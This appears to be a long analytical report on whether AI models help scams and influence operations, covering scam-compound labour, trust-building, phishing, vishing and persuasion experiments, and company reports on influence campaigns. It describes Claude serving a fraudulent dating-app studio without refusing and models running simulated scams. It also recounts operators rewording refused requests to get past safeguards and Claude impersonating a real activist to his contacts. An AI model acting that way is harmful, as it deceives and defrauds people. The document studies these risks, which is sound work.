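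As a rough check, if all 25,000 customers had been active every day and each worker had handled 100 of them, as Koorimannil did on his shifts, the studio would have needed 250 workers. The real number would be lower, because some customers surely skipped days. Koorimannil was already using AI-built software, so his pace doesn't show how many customers a worker could handle without AI.

His records also show that the number of people reached is a poor measure of automation. At 50,000 targets a month, he alone targeted about as many people in two weeks as all the dating-app personas talked with. But he chatted with only a hundred or so on a typical shift, so most of his targets probably got little more than an opening message. Mass messaging was already easy, but Claude also made it easy to write the ninety messages that came afterwards.

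The uplift depends on whether the fraud would still have been profitable with 234 wages to pay, or 490.

### What the workers in a compound do

Much of the work in a romance-baiting scam is the kind of conversation that Claude held on the dating apps. Gressel and colleagues learned from their 145 insiders that low-level workers make first contact and build trust, then hand the victim to senior staff who take the money. The researchers used floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by HR employees to work out who did what in one Myanmar division of about 300 people. They found that 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust. The other 13% included senior scammers, managers, money launderers and technical staff.

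The conversations follow detailed playbooks. In the first few exchanges, workers must find out a target's name, age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team uses this to decide whether to continue. One woman's persona worked in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask for details about it. Another survivor said that workers "just had to copy and paste" from scripts, although they also received extensive training in manipulation. Gressel and colleagues conclude that models could readily take over this work. In their week-long texting experiment, a model won more trust than trained people.

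However, the 87% is a share of the staff in a single division, not of the tasks. The same workers also register social media accounts with identities the gang has bought, which a chatbot doesn't make easier. Some victims ask for a video call. Insiders described brief calls with face-swapping software as routine, so the worker doesn't need to look like the photographs, but the compound still needs someone in front of the camera.

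From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to polish the tone of drafts, translate, and suggest replies to victims' messages that they pasted in. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious uses, such as generating many variations on the "wrong number" greeting, or trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

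The insiders said that the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI provider for each message. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) compared the cost of AI agents with that of scam-centre labour by running romance scams in a simulated online environment. It found that very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams independently, but that medium-sized open-weight models could do it and cut the cost by more than 90%. If this holds outside the simulation, cost is no longer an obstacle for gangs that can run their own models.

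The strongest commercial models resisted misuse in the same tests, although Claude had followed the studio's instructions on the dating apps without refusing. The fraud may have been more obvious in a simulated romance scam than in those instructions.

A compound might use a model simply to cut its staff. In the Myanmar division, 87% of the staff is about 260 people, which is close to the estimate for the dating apps. If a model replaced all of them, the remaining 40 or so could keep the division's income about the same, and the compound would save the cost of guarding, feeding and housing the rest. To take money from more victims, the gang would still need more senior scammers and more laundering. It could also use the model to find better victims for its existing senior scammers, which would increase victims' losses without more staff.

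### Who takes the money

Throughout the 145 interviews, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists handled the final stage. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to notice when a victim is becoming frightened, improvise an answer, and run the fake investment platform at the same time. Victims usually see small gains, and may withdraw some real money, before the scammers press them for larger payments. The fake dating agency that targeted Indonesian men divided its work similarly, using automation for reception and a person to press for payment.

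Gangs' use of people to take the money is weak evidence that a model couldn't do it. A gang saves a lot by automating the conversations that occupy most of its staff, but very little by replacing the few people who close the deal, so it would make sense to keep them even if a model were nearly as good. A manager who has seen a chatbot forget a victim's name also has reason not to trust one with a victim who is about to send $50,000.

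Simulations suggest that models can at least carry out the steps of a scam. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tests AI agents on an entire fraud, from public posts to private trust-building to the final transfer. Stronger models generally did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60 to 64% of conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 41% of the simulated population, partly by having accomplices make its scams more visible. But simulated victims have no savings to lose and no family to ask for advice, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same agents would succeed with real people.

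The dating-app studio avoided this problem by charging customers for the conversation itself. They paid by topping up an allowance, so nobody had to talk them into a large transfer. The apps could also redirect payments to outside processors, and the studio could hide this feature while app stores were reviewing the apps. In that limited sense, the studio had automated the theft as well as the chat. Anthropic doesn't say how much customers spent, but this kind of fraud probably takes much less from each victim than a fake investment, which often costs people tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

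None of these cases shows a model persuading a real victim to hand over a large sum without human help, though no provider would see a gang doing this with an open-weight model on its own computers. According to DVB, satellite images show that scammers built at least 25 new scam compounds in Myanmar between a crackdown in autumn 2025 and June 2026. They probably would not have done so if they expected to need only a few dozen people and a model.

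## Do models deceive people better than humans do?

The dating apps show that a model can keep customers talking, but not whether a person would have kept them talking longer or got more money out of them. To test that, researchers have to give similar people the same kind of deception from a model and from a human, then compare the results. Three experiments do this most directly. The model did better than humans in the smallest one, about as well in another and worse in the third.

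### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed the scam-compound insiders, tested whether a model could do the trust-building part of a romance-baiting scam. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers learned this only at the end.

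Gressel and colleagues enrolled 32 people, mostly from a university and its networks. Ten withdrew, leaving 14 women and eight men from 12 countries. The human partners, also from the university, had six hours of training and texted as part of their regular jobs. Human and AI partners had similar invented personalities and followed seven-day plans based on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept every conversation platonic.

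Afterwards, the volunteers rated how much they agreed with statements about each partner, such as that they could confide in them. The researchers averaged several scales of trust and connection into one score, which was higher for the AI partner (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. The evidence for the AI's lead was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker for reliableness, which covers things like keeping promises (p = 0.076).

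On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake investment platform that a scammer would want the victim to install. The AI partner got 46% of the volunteers to comply and the human partners got 18%.

Those percentages amount to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no statistical test of it. Every volunteer received both requests, so the result of a test would depend on how many people agreed to both, which the paper doesn't report. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. The figure would be 7% if one of the four had refused the AI, and 18% if all four had. Most researchers would not count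 either as significant.

The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its persona had first mentioned two days earlier and had been helping a friend to improve. Some volunteers may have installed the productivity app as a favour or because they preferred it.

A bigger problem is that the paper never states how many human partners took part. If two or three people did all the human texting, the experiment compared one agent with two or three individuals, and one dull texter could account for much of the gap. To fix this, the researchers would need more texters rather than more volunteers.

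A sample of 22 is enough to support the claim that this agent won more trust than these particular people did, among volunteers like these, but it is too small to show how large the advantage is. The AI's true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%, and the humans' from 7% to 39%.

The agent may have done well because the volunteers found it a good listener. One called the conversations "almost addictive". They sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI partner. One volunteer grew suspicious because the answers were so caring and asked whether the partner was using AI, but believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the volunteers may also have noticed a difference during the conversations and not minded it.

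Real scammers might have done better or worse than the university staff. Scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their quotas, so the researchers think a syndicate could probably do better than the staff did. But a scammer chatting with a hundred people in a shift can't give any of them much attention, and attention seems to be what the volunteers liked.

Others who repeated the result left out most of these doubts. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, a report for accountants, generalised it to all bots and humans. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, cites it as direct evidence that "generative AI already outperforms human operators". Gressel and colleagues themselves conclude more modestly that models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

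### Phishing emails

Phishing is easier to study than romance scams because clicks are quick to measure and a click on a safe link does no harm. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 101 people recruited around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four kinds of phishing email. Ordinary spam, lightly edited so that email programs would accept it, got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself each got 54%, and AI emails with some human correction got 56%.

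The apparent tie between AI and experts comes from comparing one good template with about 25 tailored messages. The experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join a research project, which went to everyone in their group, while the AI system looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually. With groups this small, there could also be a real gap of 25 percentage points in either direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the version published in a journal this June, reports the same figures.

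A much larger trial has since tested phishing emails that a human tailored to each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. For 3,310 of them, small models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web for the person's email address, summarised what they found and wrote a personal message. For another 100, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing did the same job by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

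Of the 99 emails from the human expert that arrived, 24 (24.2%) got a click, compared with 10.0% of the personalised AI emails. About 4% of the generic emails got a click, with little difference between those written by a human and those written by a model.

As in the texting study, the human side of the comparison relies on very few people. Here it was a single writer, a phishing researcher, and few criminals have that background. The researchers also used local models that were weak for 2026, because they assumed that a cautious attacker would avoid online services such as ChatGPT, and the university's privacy rules also discouraged their use. In a small side trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

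The models also made poor use of detailed information. Their emails worked about half as well on employees with a lot of public information about them as on those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and included fewer specific facts about the person in the final email. Greater wariness among employees with more public information probably isn't the whole explanation, because they were only slightly less likely than others to click on the generic emails.

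The paper's main finding is that personalised AI emails were clicked nearly three times as often as generic ones. This probably overstates the benefit of personalising, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers could find nothing online, and these employees clicked less. Among employees with public information, the generic AI email had a click rate of between 5.6% and 7.6%, which makes personalised emails about one and a half times as effective. That comparison covered only about 300 people, so the ratio is rough. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by one of the institutes involved, gives the ratio as 2.4, but in the paper 2.4 is the ratio of the human expert's click rate to the AI's.

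The AI emails were far cheaper, though. The expert spent 700 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. At roughly three cents an email and one click for every ten emails, the AI emails cost about 30 cents per click. A human writer would have to cost less than about 62 cents an hour to beat that. The expert would still be the better choice for an attacker who has a short list of valuable targets and cares more about how many of them click than about the cost per click.

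Differences in design help explain why the two experiments had different results. In 2024, a leading commercial model tailored its emails, the human experts did not, and they performed equally well. In the Braunschweig trial, the human also tailored the emails, the models were weaker, and the human did better. Neither experiment shows how a leading model from 2026 would compare with a person who had researched each target.

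Models seem to have improved. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 participants. Emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44% in that experiment, while emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques reached up to 79%. Czybik and colleagues also describe a trial by Bethany and colleagues on 9,129 people at a university, where AI-written emails that weren't personalised could match human ones.

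Older people are among the most likely to lose money to fraud, and results from students or university staff may not apply to them. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on at least one. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than human-written phishing. The click rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rate for generic messages in Braunschweig, although the two groups had little in common.

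The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and some received three within a few days, which probably made them more careful than usual. Heiding and Lermen count a click as a successful attack, but a real fraudster would still have had most of the work to do after the click. One of those who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told them he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

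### Scam calls

A phone call gives the deceiver less time to think than an email does, and the person on the other end can interrupt. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an agent that used a language model and an artificial voice to carry out vishing, or phishing by voice. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a file of invented information, some of it confidential. Each person took three calls. Two were innocent, and in the third the agent tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

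The agent succeeded with 124 people, or 52%. Its success depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand. Of the participants who had only been asked to behave professionally, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those given the strongest warnings, which included being told that callers had tricked the company before. Many of those who didn't give the information away offered to pass the request to a colleague or asked for it by email, as a real secretary might, without accusing the caller of anything. The agent then hung up.

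No human made the same calls, so the study can't show whether the agent was better or worse than a person. The participants had little reason to protect an invented password, and all had signed up to a research platform and agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Figueiredo and colleagues say the rates don't carry over directly to the real world.

Two studies from 2026 continue this work, but neither makes the missing comparison. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) had listeners judge recordings of the openings of scam calls, in AI and human voices, but did not ask them for personal data. That tests whether a voice gives the scam away, but a scammer also has to seem credible. In the 2024 study, 68% of participants found the calls realistic, but only 46% found the agent mostly or highly credible. *Game of Phones* (2026) has models play both the scammer and a target who tries to waste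 the scammer's time, so it involves no human victims.

### Where the experiments have to stop

None of these experiments took money from anyone, because no ethics board would allow it. The board that approved the texting study allowed researchers to mislead participants on the grounds that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, the experiment could not have worked without deception, and the researchers would explain everything as soon as it was over. A study in which people lost their savings would not meet the condition on risk.

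Researchers measure a harmless step that comes before the theft, such as clicking a link or installing an app. They don't know how many people would go on to pay. Someone who installs an app for a new friend may still refuse to transfer $5,000 into it, and a human scammer's skill at calming a frightened victim may matter more at that point than it did during the friendly chat. A model that gains more trust than humans in every experiment could still be either worse or better than they are at getting money.

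For ethical reasons, Gressel and colleagues also screened out people in severe distress, while scammers look for people who are lonely or easily led. They limited the study to a week, partly to prevent emotional attachment, so nobody has tested whether the AI's lead in trust would last for the months that a real scam can take. Volunteers also had to text both partners every day, whereas real targets can ignore the first message, and most presumably do.

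The Braunschweig trial came closest to testing people who hadn't volunteered, because the university already ran compulsory phishing training and the researchers could add their emails to it. The drawback was that the university had to warn employees a week before the first emails went out. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written and real phishing emails instead of sending the emails to the people they targeted, on the grounds that a direct test would raise "substantial ethical concerns".

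Researchers could give volunteers money and let a partner try to persuade them to hand it over. The volunteers could then lose real money, but losing $50 they were given that morning is not much like losing a pension.

Researchers can also get around the rules by using models as the victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a November study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) had ten models play an online seller who gives away garden furniture but asks for the delivery fee in advance. Eight of them played the part in almost every conversation, and 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended with the buyer paying. However, the same model played both seller and buyer, and the researchers had told the buyer that it was in a simulation. Squire warns against comparing the rates with those for real people.

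Simulated buyers can also fail in ways that people don't. In one conversation, the selling model dropped its role and warned the buyer never to send money before receiving an item. The buying model treated the warning as a prompt injection, ignored it and paid. Squire does show that many current models will run a simple scam, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment, including both sides' messages. It doesn't show whether people would fall for the scam more often than they fall for a human seller.

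*Game of Phones* acknowledges the same weakness. It says that scam tactics that beat its simulated targets "would likely fail against actual victims", who respond to psychological pressure rather than to a game's scoring rules.

### Cheap enough or good enough?

The replacement view only requires a model to match an ordinary worker at a lower cost. The texting study suggests that a model from early 2025 could do this in friendly conversation, at least against a worker with six hours of training. In Braunschweig, the models did worse than an expert but still produced clicks at a price that almost no paid writer could match. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could raise the profits of large phishing campaigns by up to 50 times, although this is a cost calculation, not an observed result.

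According to the speed-up view, people will grow warier as scams multiply, and participants' responses to warnings partly support this. Stronger warnings cut the phone agent's success by more than half. In Braunschweig, the generic emails did slightly worse than two similar training emails in 2024, which 5% to 7% of recipients clicked. Czybik and colleagues think employees may be learning. But the personalised AI emails fooled one in ten employees who had just been told to watch out for phishing.

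How much a gang gains from a model also depends on what it had before. A gang that was sending everybody the same message can use a model to personalise each one, which it couldn't previously afford to do. A gang that already has skilled people working on a few wealthy targets gains much less, and might lose money by replacing those people with a model.

All the results on human subjects come from old or small models, so they probably understate what the best models could do if they complied with requests to deceive people. An obvious next step is to repeat the Braunschweig trial with a current model and several human writers. The AI emails in the original trial cost about $120 to produce, so the main difficulty would be finding another university willing to take part.

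## Does AI-made persuasion reach and change people?

A conversation with an AI model can change people's political opinions, and the best models now do this better than champion debaters. AI companies have caught influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, but few of these operations hold conversations with people. Most publish articles and social media posts that hardly anyone reads.

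Researchers can test political persuasion more directly than fraud, because they are allowed to try to change a volunteer's mind about, for example, a tax, and can ask for the volunteer's opinion before and after. This is partly why experiments on political persuasion are far larger than those on scams.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants ended up about 9.4 points closer to the model's side, or 15.2 points closer if they had disagreed with it at the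 start.

These points measure strength of agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees.

Some of the effect came from the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and that talking with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found instead that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Hackenburg result probably deserves more weight because it comes from a much larger project and appeared with two different models.

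Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which chatbots argued for one candidate in a national election. In the American experiment, conducted with more than 2,300 people two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The shifts were smaller in the United States, where most people had probably made up their minds about Trump long before. Still, the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections.

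There is only weak evidence for the common worry that models will persuade voters more effectively by tailoring arguments to each of them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had ten-minute debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

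The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, so the experiment no longer establishes that personalisation helped. In the much larger British experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5.

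### Why models are persuasive

Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Hackenburg and his co-authors told models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of these factual claims were wrong. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a separate model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election studies, suspects that models run out of accurate information and start making things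 up.

Lying doesn't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it persuaded people no better than before. But people are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong. In a later experiment, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Invented facts therefore neither help nor harm a propagandist much.

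That later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

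Next, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the models had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

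The models' advantage over experts seems to come from speed, not from better arguments. The experiment may exaggerate this advantage, because the debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, as a paid propagandist surely would. But even the slowed-down models did about as well as coached champions and roughly twice as well as ordinary people. This fits the replacement view, because an operator with no talent for argument can get a champion debater's skill from a model and run many conversations at once.

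The speed is less useful to anyone who wants the model to pass as human, because few people would believe that a stranger typed 294 words in under a second. An operator would have to slow the model down, and it would then lose its advantage over experts, though not over an ordinary employee.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign gains little from changing someone's opinion if the person then does nothing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. Compared with a conversation about something non-political, talking with the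 persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment (about one extra signature for every eight people) and 19.7 in the other (about one for every five).

The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but they could have missed a moderate one because they compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment and eight strategies in the other.

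The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among people who did. Persuading non-supporters and getting supporters to act may therefore be separate tasks for a political operation.

In the study with the debaters, the researchers also tested whether a model could raise money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. This shows that models can influence a real decision, but a person persuaded to give an extra 21 pence from an unexpected bonus might not be persuaded to change their vote.

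### How long it lasts

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third remained after a month in the American election experiment.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the study with the debaters again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

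An effect of 1.9 points most of a year after one conversation is impressive. But anyone trying to influence an election would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

### What the operations do instead

AI companies and other investigators use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to describe how far an influence operation has spread. In the first of its six categories, the content stays within a single community on one platform. Higher categories indicate wider distribution, for example to several platforms and then to established media. The scale does not measure whether the content changed anyone's mind.

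Anthropic described nine operations in September 2026. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns on American technology policy, which are the last two in the table. The companies assigned the ratings themselves.

| Operation | Main audience | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation using a radio station | Central African Republic | Four |
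| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iran and other countries | Three |
| Fake news supporting the Awami League party | Rural Bangladesh | Three |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UN bodies, European politicians and social media users | Three |
| French agency's network of fake news sites | Readers on six continents | Two |
| Commercial election platform | Malaysia | Two |
| Campaign aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Two |
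| Fake grassroots posts supporting the government | Kenya | One |
| Russian state-media production desks | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | None given |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | United States and other countries | One |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | United States and overseas Chinese | None given |

The French network published a large volume of text but achieved little. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, used Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of journalists who didn't exist. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 other fake accounts promoted the articles.

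Anthropic thinks the agency supported whichever side was paying. One theme was the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. Several sites published almost identical articles about it within three minutes of each other, which exposed the network. Most of the articles that Anthropic found had attracted little visible response. It rated the operation Category Two because the content had spread across the network's own sites and accounts but no further.

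BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build the Malaysian platform. The platform had unusually detailed data on its audience, combining census data with millions of voter records and covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called *Malaysia Pulse*. The operators had Claude write dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, and they reworded some requests that Claude refused.

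However, much of the platform's service consisted of faking an audience. Its dashboard let users choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the Malaysian prime minister's account. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well, because it found no evidence that the content spread into real communities. Nobody has shown that the voter data made the messages more persuasive, and the experiments on personalisation suggest any gain would have been small.

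One of OpenAI's two cases is the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, in which people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial-government clients posed online as Americans. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and make comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills, and posted these on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI did not rate this campaign separately but found no evidence of "meaningful breakout".

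The people behind "Tech and Tariffs" used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and told it to depict President Trump but not China's leader. A connected network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

OpenAI depends on data centres and was a target of the false claims, so it has an interest in presenting this kind of criticism as foreign interference. But it acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had, and a few unread comic strips are not evidence that opposition to data centres comes from China.

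### The radio station

The operation that Anthropic rated highest, at Category Four, used radio. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The scripts supported Russia and the Central African government and attacked France, and the operator told Claude to make them read less like AI-generated text. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it.

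The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to investigators at All Eyes On Wagner, so it had listeners years before Claude existed. Claude made the operation easier to run by writing scripts, drafting employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and recommending which employees to keep or fire after the operator had scored their articles.

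A high Breakout rating therefore doesn't mean that AI gave an operation much uplift. Without Claude, the station could presumably have broadcast similar propaganda with more staff. AI seems to have made more difference to production at the French network, which probably couldn't have produced nearly 9,000 articles in 20 languages so cheaply without it. But the network had few readers, while the station had a larger audience.

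Russian state media also benefited from existing audiences. Four people used Claude to turn news and official statements into finished articles and broadcast scripts for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. At least some of this material went on air. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude, and one post that it matched exactly to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views on Telegram.

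### A willing listener

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. The conversation experiments paid people to take part, which ensured that they received the message. In the study with the debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes, so paying them cost about £2.80 per conversation. A state could afford to pay a million people at that rate, but it would struggle to keep the payments secret.

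In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both reaching people and changing their minds. In experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. Including the cost of finding an audience in the real world, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But a campaign can easily buy more advertising, and would find it much harder to get more people to talk to a chatbot.

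That estimate may now understate how persuasive the models are. Chen and colleagues used versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 and instructed them to build rapport and listen sympathetically, an approach based on research into door-to-door canvassing. In the British experiments, a similar canvassing strategy did worse than simply telling a model to be persuasive. A newer model with a fact-heavy approach would probably do better, but it would still depend on people being willing to talk to it.

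A less persuasive message can have more influence if enough people see it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation contacts a million people and 1% of them talk to its model long enough to move by 13 points. The average shift across everyone contacted is only 0.13 points. An advertisement that everyone sees and that moves each person by half a point would achieve nearly four times as much. To match it, the operation would need almost 4% of the people it contacts to have a full conversation.

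Most operations avoid this problem by not trying to start conversations, but they then lose much of what makes models persuasive. A short comment on X can't answer objections or include dozens of claims. The people behind "Tech and Tariffs" often asked ChatGPT for a set number of comments with a low character limit. This makes it easy to post in bulk, and may impress managers who count posts, but the comments are unlike the conversations in the experiments, or even the 200-word messages.

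Some operators have goals other than changing opinions. The accounts behind the data-centre campaign tried to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, although ChatGPT refused to write the personal attacks. Abuse can intimidate its target even if nobody else reads it, so a campaign with a low Breakout rating can still do harm.

The low ratings may also reflect which operations companies catch, and when. Anthropic can sometimes detect an operation while it is still being built, and it banned the French agency before its sites had found a real audience. Outside investigators can also find public posts more easily than private conversations. OpenAI notes that one Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models running on local computers, where no AI company would see the conversations. In the 2025 British experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model about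 as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, so using an open-weight model wouldn't necessarily make an operation much less persuasive.

### What would close the gap

Operators who struggle to find an audience can impersonate someone their targets already know. Anthropic found one operation doing this and linked it to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his writing style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also had Claude use nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

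This resembles the experiments much more than a network of fake news sites does, and in one respect it may be more powerful than they were. Participants in the study with the debaters were talking to strangers, and the researchers note that messages from someone a person knows can be unusually effective. The contacts had a reason to answer and some reason to trust what they read, as victims do late in a romance scam.

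Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, based on how far its content had spread across platforms. That rating is a poor measure of the effect of private conversations, which could change many minds without producing a public post. Anthropic reports no measurement of the contacts' opinions, so the conversations may also have changed no minds. Google said in September that it had not seen interactive bots succeed in a live campaign, and it could still be right.

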